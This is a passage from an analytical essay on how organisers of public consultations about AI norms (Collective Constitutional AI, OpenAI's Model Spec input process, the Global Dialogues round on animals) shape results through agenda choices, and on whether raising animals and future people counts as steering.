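| AI agents (November 2025) | Stanford and its partners | Survey questions about agents | Nothing that others voted on |
| AI policies (October 2025) | Stanford, using a Colorado law | Proposals from the law | Nothing that others voted on |
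| Animal communication (2025) | Collective Intelligence Project and Earth Species Project | Scenarios and questions, many with fixed answers | Free-text answers that others could rate |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (August 2025) | OpenAI | Prompts with four answers each | Reasons and scoring criteria |
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Anthropic and Collective Intelligence Project | Starting statements, then one another's | New statements |

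The organisers of the agents forum were open about where their questions came from. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the subject as "tech policy and product development decisions where there are difficult tradeoffs". These are decisions that companies already know they have to make. A payments company, for example, has no obvious reason to ask about livestock. A question about where "users" see value also leaves out people who are affected by an agent but don't use it.

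Outside experts vetted the briefing materials for the agents forum for balance and accuracy. This protects participants from a one-sided account of the topic but does not affect which topic they are given. The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped to vet the materials, says in its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it developed its own Global Dialogues round on agents "in close partnership" with the forum. If the two consultations reach similar conclusions, part of the reason may be that the same people helped to design both.

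The wearables forum also had a control group, which answered the surveys at the start and the end without taking part in the discussions. Comparing the two groups shows how much deliberation changed opinions, but not how much the agenda mattered, because both groups answered the organisers' questions.

Citizens' panels usually give members more room, since they write their own recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports on a European Commission panel of about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states, who wrote 23 recommendations over three months. AI was one of many subjects under "democratic resilience". The members asked for solidarity across generations, which is the closest any of these processes came to addressing future people, though they may have meant only generations now alive. The Commission says the recommendations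 will inform its work, but it still decides what to do with them.

Some campaigners want someone other than companies and governments to convene public consultations on AI. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for a citizens' assembly that is independent of both and represents humanity's diversity. That would change who sets the agenda, but somebody would still have decided that the assembly should discuss the pace of AI rather than, for example, its effects on animals.

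### What people said when organisers asked about animals

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How does the world feel about the possibility of understanding other species?* reports the results of the animal round. Of those surveyed, 84.9 per cent favoured strict rules for businesses that make money from animals and use AI to interpret them, and 68.3 per cent would ban using such AI to deceive animals for commercial gain. When asked which decisions "nature's voices" should inform, 61.5 per cent chose agriculture and food systems.

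Support for legal protection depended heavily on the question. The organisers asked whether animals should have a right to a representative, such as a lawyer, if AI gave people better insight into their needs, and 42.6 per cent said yes. They also asked participants to choose among three approaches to protecting animals:

- building relationships and communication with animals (63.2 per cent)
- including all voices in shared decisions (25.0 per cent)
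- granting legal rights and representation (11.8 per cent)

These answers are consistent, because a person can think that animals should have lawyers and still think that relationships matter more. But whoever wrote the two questions made it possible for an advocate of legal rights to say truthfully that more than four in ten people support legal representation, and for an opponent to say just as truthfully that fewer than one in eight chose it.

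Because 63.2 per cent put relationships first, that approach would have beaten either of the other two one-to-one, so the order of pairwise votes would not have changed the winner. The options the organisers left out could have mattered more. Nobody could choose to leave the treatment of animals as it is, so the result does not show how many people wanted no new protection.

The way organisers group answers can change the impression a result gives, even after everyone has responded. One question was who should own a recording of animal communication. The community protecting the animals got 39.7 per cent, the person who made the recording got 32.8 per cent, and the animals themselves got 17.3 per cent. The Collective Intelligence Project adds the figures for the community and the animals, and reports that 57 per cent think either the animals or their protectors should own it. Adding the figures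 for the community and the person who made the recording instead would show that 72.5 per cent want humans to own it.

Earth Species Project's *Annual Report 2025* says the survey found "strong public support for animals having a say in democratic decision-making". That fits the answers to one scenario, in which future AI systems combine data from people, wildlife and environmental sensors to guide community decisions. The scenario appealed to 79.2 per cent of respondents, although three-quarters of those found it only "somewhat" appealing. The claim fits less well with the finding that 25 per cent chose shared decision-making over the other two approaches.

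Participants also used the free-text questions to raise points that the fixed answers left out. One wrote that people can barely tolerate differences of skin colour, "let alone some entirely different species". In Pakistan, 94 per cent agreed with this statement, compared with 16 per cent in Canada. Another participant predicted that better technology for understanding animals would only lead to more misuse, and most respondents agreed.

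The organiser of the assembly on AI norms wants to know whether an AI system that advises a farmer should give weight to the livestock's interests, but participants in the Global Dialogues round were mostly asked about AI that interprets what animals communicate. The round doesn't answer her question, because someone who wants strict rules on using machines to deceive animals might not want a chatbot to mention hen welfare when a farmer asks about feed prices.

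### When participants could write the statements

Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) could have brought up the subject of animals themselves. The researchers used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and can add their own. They asked participants to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

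The organisers began with 21 seed statements of their own. In pilots without seed statements, participants were often confused and proposed rules that were out of scope. None of the seeds mentions animals or future generations, although one says the AI shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity.

Nine of the 21 seeds are among the 75 principles in the final list, either nearly word for word or merged with similar statements. Huang and colleagues think the choice of seeds is unlikely to have made a material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were more likely to see the seeds. Participants also wrote several near-copies of the seeds and might have proposed the same ideas anyway. Still, the overlap suggests that the organisers' examples did more than show people the right format.

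There is also good evidence that participants could raise a group the organisers hadn't thought of. No seed statement mentions disabled people, yet several participants asked for AI to be accessible to disabled people, and a principle to that effect made the final list. But none of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) names animals or future people, though many refer to "humans" or "humanity".

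One explanation for the absence of a rule on animals is that most people do not think of animals when they are invited to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!". Another is that somebody proposed one and it was dropped at a later stage. The organisers removed about three-quarters of the submitted statements as duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They used criteria fixed in advance and, where possible, rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, but deciding what is irrelevant is still a way of setting the agenda. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that a model cannot report anything just because its constitution tells it to. The same reasoning would presumably have removed a rule that AI should report cruelty to animals.

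The principle closest to protecting animals is to choose the response that "least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty". It comes from a seed statement that the organisers based on Anthropic's existing principles, which draw partly on the United Nations' declaration of human rights. So although this principle could apply to animals, it began as a rule about the treatment of people.

### How the answers became principles

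To choose among the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they voted on all the statements, and in this case it found two. For a statement s, the score multiplies the estimated share of each group g that agrees:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

The scoring is meant to stop a large group from overriding a small one. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, which set an effective threshold of 0.723. They chose 95 because Anthropic's own constitution contained that many, and matching it made the two documents easier to compare and reduced the risk of training problems. The length of the company's document therefore determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

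This method favours topics that people already discuss over those they have not thought about, because a "pass / unsure" vote lowers a statement's score as much as a vote against it. Suppose 95 per cent of the first group agrees with a rule on animals, while in the second group 70 per cent agree, 10 per cent disagree and 20 per cent are unsure. The score is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67, and the rule fails. If the unsure people had split in the same proportions as the rest of their group, the second figure would be 87.5 per cent and the score about 0.83, which is easily enough to pass. Counting unsure votes this way is reasonable if the aim is to include only rules with firm support.

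A statement's score can also depend on votes about other subjects, because those votes help to determine the groups. Suppose 172 of 200 participants agree with the rule on animals, and the voting divides the 200 into groups of 150 and 50. If the 28 who don't agree are spread across the two groups in proportion to their size, 86 per cent of each group agrees, the score is about 0.74, and the rule passes. If all 28 are in the smaller group, only 44 per cent of that group agrees and the score falls to 0.44. An organiser who added several statements about free speech could therefore alter the groups and change whether the rule on animals passed, without changing anybody's opinion of it.

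Three people then merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain weight just because many participants had submitted it. After the merging, the organisers reworded each statement as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

OpenAI's participants had less influence over the principles, because they judged particular answers and did not vote on general rules. A researcher, and separately an automated system, looked for the largest gaps between the participants' rankings and a model's interpretation of the Model Spec, and proposed changes to close them. Participants agreed with the model's interpretation about 80 per cent of the time. The gaps were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A disagreement about animals could appear only if OpenAI had chosen a prompt that brought it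 out.

The choice of prompts can also determine which rule researchers infer from participants' answers. If participants see only a farmer's question about the cheapest legal housing for hens, and most prefer an answer that doesn't comment on welfare, a researcher might infer that a model should not raise animal welfare unless the user does. If they see only a request for help with hurting a dog, and most prefer a refusal, the researcher might infer that a model should protect animals from its users. Each rule fits the answers it was drawn from, and the same people could have given both sets of answers. OpenAI acknowledges that its selection of prompts shaped the feedback, and that it did not check its final proposals with the participants.

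OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting the rest aside for reasons of principle or practicality. A proposed change is less likely to succeed the higher the rule it affects ranks in the document's hierarchy of instructions, so the public has the least influence over the rules that override all others.

### What stays in force when an assembly is silent

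If an assembly recommends nothing on animals, the default is each developer's existing practice, which can vary because every company writes its own document.

Anthropic's 2023 list of 58 principles names neither animals nor future people, although one principle concerns which response is "less risky for humanity in the long run". The company takes a different approach in *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, where it says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. A model trained this way may well give weight to animals or future people, but how much weight it gives them in a particular case depends largely on its judgment.

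OpenAI relies more on explicit instructions. The 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* contains a "chain of command", which specifies which instructions take priority, and a set of red-line principles. OpenAI introduces the red lines by saying that human safety and human rights are paramount to its mission. That commitment could cover future people, but as worded it does not cover animals.

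The default can also change after an assembly has ended. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an evolving document, and the company can add or remove a rule on animals without asking the members who declined to recommend one.

A default based on judgment is particularly hard to describe to an assembly. The organiser could print a written rule next to the alternatives, but if a model weighs each case, she would have to tell members what it usually does, perhaps by showing them examples. Her choice of examples would affect how satisfactory the default looked, and the worse the median member thinks the default is, the stricter the draft that member will accept in a yes-or-no vote. An organiser could therefore push members towards a strict rule by showing the model's most callous responses, or towards no rule by showing its most considerate ones.

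Principles that don't mention animals can still influence how a model talks about them. Huang and colleagues compared the model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's 2023 principles, neither of which mention animals. Asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the public model said that dogfighting "should absolutely be banned" because it is cruel and causes immense suffering. The other model declined to give advice and suggested a more compassionate conversation. Huang and colleagues attribute such differences to the public model's tendency to actively discourage harm where the other model disengages.

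This is one pair of answers, and the researchers wrote their prompts to bring out differences between the models, so it doesn't measure how the models treat animals in general. But it shows why an organiser can't assume that leaving animals off the agenda has no effect on them. The other rules an assembly adopts may change how a model behaves towards animals, even though nobody considered those rules with animals in mind.

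### Which of the results apply

McKelvey's theorem does not apply to any of the six consultations, because none held a series of binding votes. Participants answered survey questions, ranked answers or voted on separate statements, and no vote replaced a policy in force. For the same reason, the theorem about setters who choose each proposal after seeing the last vote does not apply either. The Collective Intelligence Project can choose the subject of its next round after reading the answers to the previous one, but the answers are not binding.

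The theorem could apply if a company asked a series of assemblies to vote on amendments to its rules, with each assembly starting from the version the last one had adopted. If the votes were binding and the amendments covered several dimensions at once, whoever drafted the amendments would have much the same power as the organiser in the triangle example.

Other results fit better, though some of them only by analogy.

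| Agenda power | Example | Result that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the topic | Animals in one consultation and not in the others | None of the theorems on questions, which compare only matters on both agendas |
| Choosing the options | Three ways to protect animals, with no option to change nothing | An option that is not on the list cannot win under any procedure |
| Choosing connected questions | OpenAI's prompts, from which others infer rules | Dietrich's theorems, if the final rules must be consistent |
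| Including similar statements | Several near-copies of one idea on Polis | Independence of clones, which merging by hand imitates |
| Grouping answers | Adding up the answers on who owns a recording | Levine and Plott's work, by analogy, since nobody voted between sets |
| Setting the default | A developer's existing rules | Romer and Rosenthal's analysis, if members vote on one draft |

Dietrich's impossibility theorems apply to a group that must give a complete and consistent set of answers. The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI did not require this, so the theorems do not imply that their procedure is a dictatorship. Their list includes instructions to go along with the conversation "without filter" and to be the "least scary", and they left any conflict to be resolved in the model's training. But if a rule violates independence, adding or removing other questions can still change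 its result. Group-aware consensus violates independence, as the example with 200 participants shows, and so does a cut-off that admits a fixed number of ideas. The rule on animals could fail because participants liked enough other statements better.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, an agenda setter can move a policy only as far as a majority will accept. An AI developer that collects opinions and then decides for itself needs no majority, so this limit does not protect participants in its consultations. Their protection, if they have any, is that the company has published what they said and would be embarrassed to ignore it. OpenAI released its data, as did Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, so outsiders can at least check how the organisers got from the answers to the conclusions.

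Mackie's finding that cycles are rare also offers limited reassurance about these processes, because none of the agenda powers in the table depends on a cycle. Most participants in Collective Constitutional AI agreed on most statements, but the organisers' decisions about scope, merging and the threshold could still change the final list.

No theorem covers the choice of topic, so only evidence can show how much it matters, and the evidence so far is weak. A sample of Americans who could write their own rules for a chatbot produced no principle on animals, while a global sample who answered questions about animals had strong views on them. But the two groups came from different countries, in different years, and considered different uses of AI. Organisers could test the effect directly without much difficulty by recruiting two samples from the same population, giving both the same instructions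 on the same platform, and adding a seed statement about animals to only one of them. If a principle on animals then reached the final list in that sample alone, and the result held when others repeated the test, the organisers' choice would be the most likely explanation.

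## Whether putting animals and future people on the agenda is steering

If two matched samples reached different conclusions because only one had heard a question about animals, the organisers' choice of topic would have mattered. People could still disagree about which sample the organisers had steered.

### Sixty to forty

Suppose an assembly of 100 is choosing between two norms for an AI system that advises farmers. Under the permissive norm, the system answers any question about running a farm. Under the cautious norm, it refers the farmer to a vet or an engineer whenever a mistake could do serious harm. Members discuss costs, delays and human safety, and 60 of them prefer the permissive norm. The organiser then raises the effects on animals, such as what happens to a herd if the system gets a drug dose wrong. Fifteen of the 60 switch, and the cautious norm wins 55 to 45.

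The result reversed because fifteen people changed their minds, not because of the voting rule. Both votes had two options, everyone voted honestly, and the majority won each time. Theorems that take opinions as fixed do not settle whether the group was better off before or after the change.

The group's 60 to 40 split before she raised animals already depended on her choices, because she had picked the earlier topics, so it is not a neutral baseline for judging whether she steered the group. The second result is not the right one merely because it came later, when members knew more. If the next topic were small farms that cannot afford a vet's visit, twelve members might switch back, and the permissive norm would win by 57 to 43. A further topic might reverse that result too, and nobody has a complete list of topics.

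Steering cannot simply mean changing the result either. If the group had started at 70 to 30, the same fifteen changes of mind would have left the permissive norm ahead by 55 to 45. The organiser would have done the same thing in both cases but changed the result in only one.

Members who hear about the animals can still decide that the animals do not affect their choice, as 45 of the 60 did, whereas members who never hear about them do not get to make that decision. This is a reason to raise the topic, but it is also a reason to raise every other relevant topic. It also assumes that members feel free to dismiss what they hear. If the organiser gives a whole morning to livestock, members may conclude that she considers livestock important, and some of the fifteen may have switched for that reason.

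### Leaving a topic out

In the early 1960s, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised researchers who looked for power only in the decisions people took. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they used "nondecision-making" to mean limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Carpenter (2023), in *Agenda Democracy*, quotes their 1962 article, which describes a powerful person who keeps public debate to issues that are "comparatively innocuous" to him. A company would be doing this if it sponsored an assembly and allowed a question only if it could accept any answer.

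An organiser may also avoid a topic without pressure from the developer. Bachrach and Baratz discuss a president who sends Congress only the bills he expects it to like. Even if Congress passes all of them, that does not show that he has power over it. Similarly, the organiser might leave out animals because she expects the developer to ignore any recommendation about them. If the developer then adopts everything the assembly recommends, the assembly will look more influential than it is.

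Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the concept is confused because it does not distinguish covert control from a general "mobilization of bias", the tendency of a community's habits and institutions to favour some issues over others. The objection applies to consultations on AI. Five of the six in the previous section had no questions about animals, but there is no evidence that anyone suppressed the subject. The organisers may never have thought of it, or it may have been outside their brief. Whether anyone suppressed it matters for assigning blame, but the result is 60 to 40 in either case.

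Debnam also argued that the ordinary study of decisions could do anything the new concept required. This is probably true for an assembly, because somebody draws up the list of topics, and a researcher with access to the drafts and minutes could find out whether anyone proposed animals as a topic and who objected.

An agenda isn't flawed just because it leaves things out. Carpenter points out that every agenda restricts debate, and that a restricted agenda can be more democratic if it lets people focus on what matters most to them. He suggests asking how far the agenda is from the one people want, whether the people it disadvantages can contest it, and whether the gap is temporary.

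### Dahl's criterion

Robert Dahl, one of the researchers whom Bachrach and Baratz had criticised, later made control of the agenda one of five criteria for a democratic process. Under this criterion, only the citizens should have the opportunity to decide which matters come up for decision and how. In *What Would Dahl Say?*, O'Flynn and Sood apply all five criteria to mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens who meet to deliberate on behalf of a larger public. They find that mini-publics have done poorly on agenda control.

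One of their examples shows how an omission can rule out an answer that nobody has argued against. The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform in British Columbia could recommend a new voting system, but it had to keep the provincial legislature at 79 seats. This excluded systems that need a larger legislature. Several commentators think one of these might have given members the stronger local representation they seemed to want.

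Dahl's criterion, however, counts against the organiser whether she includes animals or leaves them out, because the members should make that choice. If the members controlled the agenda and never mentioned animals, they would still meet the criterion. As O'Flynn and Sood explain it, control should belong to the adults whom the decisions bind, who do not include livestock or people not yet born.

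### Those who cannot ask

The case for including them therefore rests more on the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a strong form of the principle in a 2007 article, and a 2021 post on the blog *Knowledge Should Be Free* summarizes the steps of his argument.

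A national quota on fishing binds only the country's own fishermen, but it also affects foreign ones. So a rule that gives a say only to those a law binds leaves out people with a stake in it. Goodin thinks it would be incoherent to instead include everyone the decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and the group cannot decide until its membership is settled. He therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome would affect, compared with the status quo.

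In the farming example, this version covers the livestock only once the organiser has asked the assembly to choose a norm, because their treatment may depend on which norm wins. If she asks only who should own the data a farmer enters, the outcome might not affect the animals, and they would then have no claim to consideration. The principle can be used to identify whose interests count under a given agenda, but it helps much less in choosing the agenda. Goodin recognised this difficulty. Almost everyone has a stake in something that could come up for decision, so the principle implies that everyone in the world should help to set the agenda, which is impossible.

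Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* is about who should have a vote, and animals and unborn people cannot use one. Applying the all-affected-interests principle to them means extending it to say that a group should at least consider the interests of those who cannot take part. Someone who thinks of democracy as a relationship between people who can answer one another may reject this extension.

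John Stuart Mill, in a passage that O'Flynn and Sood quote, gave a reason to take seriously the case for putting animals and future people on the agenda. Even when a ruling class means no harm, he wrote, "the interest of the excluded is always in danger of being overlooked". His remedy was to let excluded people defend themselves. Animals and future people cannot do that, nor can they use most of the methods Carpenter lists for forcing a new subject onto an agenda, such as petitions, protests and lawsuits. Campaigners against slavery in Britain and the United States petitioned legislatures to take up a subject that many politicians had assumed they could not or should not touch. Livestock cannot petition anyone, so the fact that they have not asked for a place on the agenda is no evidence about their interests.

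People can ask on their behalf, and animal charities do. But the animals did not choose these representatives and cannot dismiss a bad one.

### Why inclusion can be steering

The organiser may know how raising the subject of animals will affect members' views, and she may want that effect. Suppose she supports an animal charity and has run a pilot in which about 15 per cent of participants switched from the permissive norm to the cautious one after the subject was raised. She then puts the subject on the agenda. The members hear only true statements and vote as they like, but many people would still say that she had steered them.

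O'Flynn and Sood illustrate the complaint with immigration. An organisation that secretly opposes immigration could put immigrants' rights on the same agenda as terrorism, and one that favours it could pair them with the globalisation of capital. Each would be choosing the second topic for its effect on the discussion of immigration.

A defender of including animals could reply that they are relevant to farm advice, because its norms directly affect how livestock are treated, whereas terrorism need not have much to do with a decision about immigrants' rights. I think relevance is a fair test if people apply it to each agenda separately. Effects on animals are relevant to an assembly on farm advice but hardly to one on AI glasses, so an organiser who raised them at both would have to explain why. The test cannot settle every case, though, because people who oppose immigration would presumably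 say that terrorism is relevant.

Another complaint is that members would not have raised animals themselves. Collective Constitutional AI produced no principle on animals, although participants could write their own statements. But people may not mention a subject because it never occurred to them, because they considered it and thought it unimportant, or because they expected others to laugh. Only in the second case have members judged the topic and rejected it.

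Other omitted topics are a harder problem, because each one she adds takes time from the rest. O'Flynn and Sood give the example of a group of 20 with five hours for discussion, where each member has an average of 15 minutes to speak. With five topics, that is three minutes on each, and a sixth reduces it to two and a half. The people who label training data might have a claim to the time that would go to discussing animals, and so might speakers of languages that AI systems handle badly.

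One way to rank these claims is by who might lose. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* discusses a reading of the principle on which people have a claim to take part only if a decision could impose burdens or costs on them, not if they would merely miss a benefit. On this reading, a topic should rank higher if the decision could seriously harm someone who has no other protection. A herd that might receive the wrong drug would rank quite high. But ranking the herd this way assumes that harm to a cow is the relevant kind of cost, which people who object to the topic may deny.

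### Levine and Plott's defence

Levine and Plott had a personal reason to think about these questions, since they had designed the agenda that led their flying club to choose the fleet they wanted. In *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, they start from the impossibility results of social choice theory and argue that if a group has no preference independent of a procedure, it is meaningless to accuse an agenda setter of subverting the group's preference.

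This defence works best when majorities cycle. Whichever of the three rules is chosen, a majority of Ines, Tom and Ruth would prefer another, so an organiser who gets them to adopt the strict rule has not overridden a collective wish for a different one. The defence works less well for the club, where a different fleet was the Condorcet winner by Levine and Plott's own reconstruction. They could reply that a series of direct votes is also a procedure, and that the group preferred that fleet only according to that procedure. But the members had agreed to decide by majority, so a member could reasonably object, by the club's own standard, that a majority preferred another fleet.

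The argument does not fit the 60 to 40 case very well either. Before the discussion of animals, a majority clearly prefers the permissive norm, and afterwards a majority clearly prefers the cautious one. The dispute is about how members came to hold their opinions, not how to combine them. Someone could accept everything Levine and Plott say about combining preferences and still object to the organiser's choice of topic.

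They draw the line at an agenda setter who exploits a trusted role for private gain without disclosing it. An organiser nearly always has a trusted role, because members assume that she has chosen the questions fairly. She can address the disclosure problem by telling members how and why she chose the questions.

It is less clear what counts as private gain. A developer that kept animals off the agenda to avoid the cost of a new rule would gain privately, so Levine and Plott's standard can rule out leaving an item off as well as putting one on. An organiser who hides her support for an animal charity gains nothing for herself. If "private" means financial or selfish, she meets the standard, which seems too lenient, because members could reasonably feel just as deceived. It would be better to count any purpose, even an admirable one, that she conceals from the members and that they did not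 trust her to pursue.

### Why some agendas are still worse than others

Although no agenda is neutral, the organiser shouldn't simply choose the one she likes, because agendas can be compared by a standard that doesn't depend on her preferences. In the example with 21 members and five options, all four agendas influenced the outcome. Three eliminated the Condorcet winner in the first vote, while the fourth led to it and was the best by that standard.

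Agendas can be judged by a similar standard even when no option beats all the others. The triangle assembly had no majority winner, but its members ended with a policy that each of them liked less than the default. An agenda that leads to that policy is worse than one that does not.

A similar dispute arose over nudging, which means influencing people's choices by the way one presents them, without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in *Nudge* (2008), give the example of a school cafeteria. The food has to be in some order, and the order affects what children eat, so whoever arranges it cannot avoid influencing them. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010), in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, replied that even if influence is unavoidable, not every deliberate use of it is acceptable. They were particularly concerned about influence that exploits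 flaws in people's decision-making, because it reduces people's control over their own choices.

Thaler and Sunstein also set limits on nudging. They thought that people should be able to avoid a nudge easily, and that a government should not adopt a policy it could not or would not defend in public.

Raising a topic is less worrying than a nudge in one respect, because it gives members a reason they can examine and reject, whereas a default can work simply because people tend to leave things as they are. By this measure, an organiser who drafts a strict rule on animals that stands unless members strike it out needs more justification than one who only asks them to discuss animals. Omitting a topic is more worrying than a nudge in another respect, because members cannot see what the organiser has left out, while a child in the cafeteria can still see the fruit at the far end of the counter.

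### Aim, justification and effect

People who demand a neutral agenda may mean different things. Neutrality of aim requires the organiser to choose no part of the agenda in order to favour a particular result. Neutrality of justification requires her to have reasons for her choices that do not depend on one side being right about the substance. Neutrality of effect is the same as the outcome neutrality discussed in earlier sections.

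She cannot guarantee that her design will be neutral in effect. If both including and omitting animals are acceptable, the group that starts at 60 to 40 will reach different results under the two designs. The group that starts at 70 to 30 will reach the same result under both, but only because of opinions she does not control.

The organiser can have a neutral aim even if she knows the likely effect of including a topic. She can know from her pilot that fifteen members will probably become more cautious and still include animals for a different reason. A useful test is whether she would have kept the topic if the pilot had shown fifteen members moving the other way. Outsiders cannot easily check this because they cannot observe her motives, but she can make her answer more believable by choosing and publishing the topics before she runs any pilot.

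Carpenter judges Senator Depew by his aim in proposing to add federal supervision of elections to the amendment on electing senators directly. If Depew was sincere, Carpenter says, he made the agenda more democratic by adding race to the subjects under discussion. If he was only being strategic, he made it less democratic, because many people would have liked a straight vote on direct election alone and his clause took that choice away. But the added clause had the same effect on that vote whatever his motives, so the second half of the argument is about the options and not about Depew. An organiser can avoid this part of the problem, whatever her aims, by adding a question about animals and leaving the original questions for members to vote on separately.

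Neutrality of justification is the standard she can most plausibly meet. She could adopt a general rule, such as "Include any group that the decision could seriously harm and that cannot raise the matter itself", and apply it even where she would dislike the effect on the vote. The rule would cover young children and livestock. It would not cover the owners of small farms, who can speak for themselves, but she would need to ensure that some of them were present or that the expert witnesses discussed the farmers' costs.

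Someone who thinks animals do not matter morally will object that the rule is not neutral, because it treats harm to animals as a reason to discuss them. The organiser could adopt a weaker rule and include any group whose interests a substantial share of the public thinks should count. She could use surveys to check whether a group qualifies, without taking a side herself. Animals would probably qualify, since most people in the Global Dialogues round would ban the use of AI to deceive animals for profit.

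The weaker rule also has a drawback, because it admits only groups that enough people already care about. It would have excluded enslaved people wherever most free citizens were indifferent to them. An organiser has to choose between a rule that rests on an assumption about who matters and a rule that leaves existing neglect in place, but she can publish her choice so that people can argue about it.

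### Asking whether and asking how

Even if the organiser has good reasons for including animals, the wording of the question can favour one side. Asking "How should AI norms take account of animals?" assumes that they should. The question "Should AI norms take account of animals?" avoids that assumption, but members may disagree about what would follow from a yes.

Two hypothetical groups, each with 100 members, are choosing among no rule, the mild rule and the strict rule. In each group, some members rank no rule first and the mild rule second, some rank the mild rule first and no rule second, and the rest rank the strict rule first and the mild rule second. These three camps have 55, 30 and 15 members in Group A, and 40, 35 and 25 in Group B.

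| Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "How strict should the rule be?", with the mild and strict rules as options | Mild, by 85 to 15 | Mild, by 75 to 25 |
| "Should there be a rule?", if members expect a mild one | No, by 55 to 45 | Yes, by 60 to 40 |
| "Should there be a rule?", if members expect a strict one | No, by 85 to 15 | No, by 75 to 25 |
| All three options, in one-to-one votes | No rule | Mild rule |

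When asked the "how" question, a large majority of each group chooses the mild rule, although most of Group A wants no rule at all. A report that 85 per cent of Group A chose the mild rule would therefore be accurate but misleading. The "whether" question gives the right answer in Group A, but in Group B the result depends on which rule members expect. The 35 members who like the mild rule best vote yes if they expect to get it, and no if they fear that the organisers will write a strict one.

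Putting all three options to members avoids both problems. The "how" question is still reasonable if a group has already answered the "whether" question or if that question is not open. An assembly in a country that bans cruelty to pets need not vote on whether an AI system should consider dogs at all before discussing what the system should do when a user asks how to hurt one. Asking "whether" is also not always more neutral, because it presents a group's standing as open. Few organisers would ask an assembly whether the interests of disabled people should count.

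The organiser could also ask whose interests AI systems should take into account, and offer a list that includes users, bystanders, future people, animals and the company's shareholders. Members would then consider animals without hearing that she thinks them especially important. She would still have to decide who goes on the list, but adding a line to a list takes much less time than adding a session to the programme.

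### How animals and future people differ

The arguments for including animals differ from those for including future people, though organisers may be inclined to treat the two groups as a single topic because neither can attend.

Most disagreement about animals concerns how much they matter. Livestock are alive now, and researchers can study how a farming practice affects them. Many people readily accept that it would be wrong to poison water that people will drink in a hundred years, but they disagree more about how much weight distant effects should have and whether anybody can predict them. An organiser who raises animals is likely to be accused of assuming a moral view, while one who raises future people is likely to be accused of asking members to guess.

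Goodin's problem with "actually affected" interests also becomes more literal here. Large decisions about technology can influence who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who will ever exist. A group cannot list the future people its decision will affect, because a different decision would produce a different list. The problem applies to livestock too, since a rule that discouraged some kinds of farming would reduce the number of animals farmers breed. The organiser can avoid identifying individuals by asking about conditions, such as whether people in 2100 will be able to change a rule the assembly adopts now.

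Future people may also be able to take part in later deliberations. O'Flynn and Sood discuss a deliberative poll on education in Northern Ireland that admitted only parents of school-aged children, and so excluded adults who planned to have children later. Those adults could join a later poll and ask for different policies. Similarly, people born in 2040 may sit in assemblies on AI norms and reverse an earlier assembly's decision, if it is reversible. Livestock will never sit in an assembly, so if organisers keep leaving them out, nobody with their interests will ever be there to object.

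The members' interests also differ between the two cases. If the assembly considers livestock, the cost of a strict rule falls mostly on farmers and the people who buy their products. Some of them will probably be members, but other members will have little at stake. If it considers future people, every member belongs to the generation that would bear the costs, not the one that would benefit. Members with young children or grandchildren may care about what happens in fifty years, but their concern ends well before the period in which some of the largest effects might occur. Mill's warning therefore applies to both cases, but the members are more disinterested judges of the livestock's claims than of future people's.

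The organiser should therefore ask about animals and future people separately. A single question about "those who cannot speak for themselves" would combine them in one vote, and members who wanted only one of the two rules might reject both, as the assembly of three did with its package.

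## Procedures that share out control of the agenda

An organiser who has to defend every topic she includes or omits could let other people make some of those choices. Public bodies have tried several ways of doing this, and theorists have proposed others. Each gives other people control of only part of the agenda, so how animals and future people fare depends on which part the organiser gives up and who receives it.

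### Citizens who pick the topic

In Belgium's small German-speaking community, known as East Belgium, one group of citizens chooses the topics that another group discusses. The community's parliament created the first group, a permanent Citizens' Council, on 25 February 2019, according to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026). *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, by Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, describes the procedure. A lottery fills the council's 24 seats. The council asks the public and politicians for suggestions, picks a topic and phrases the question. Then a temporary assembly of other randomly selected citizens writes recommendations, and politicians have to give a reasoned reply.

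Politicians originally had no control over the topics, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Ostbelgien Model* that the parliament's Bureau, where the party groups set the parliamentary agenda, must now propose at least one topic. Members of parliament wanted to be able to ask for citizens' advice on their coming priorities. That is a reasonable wish, but the change could let the parliament take back some of the control it had given away.

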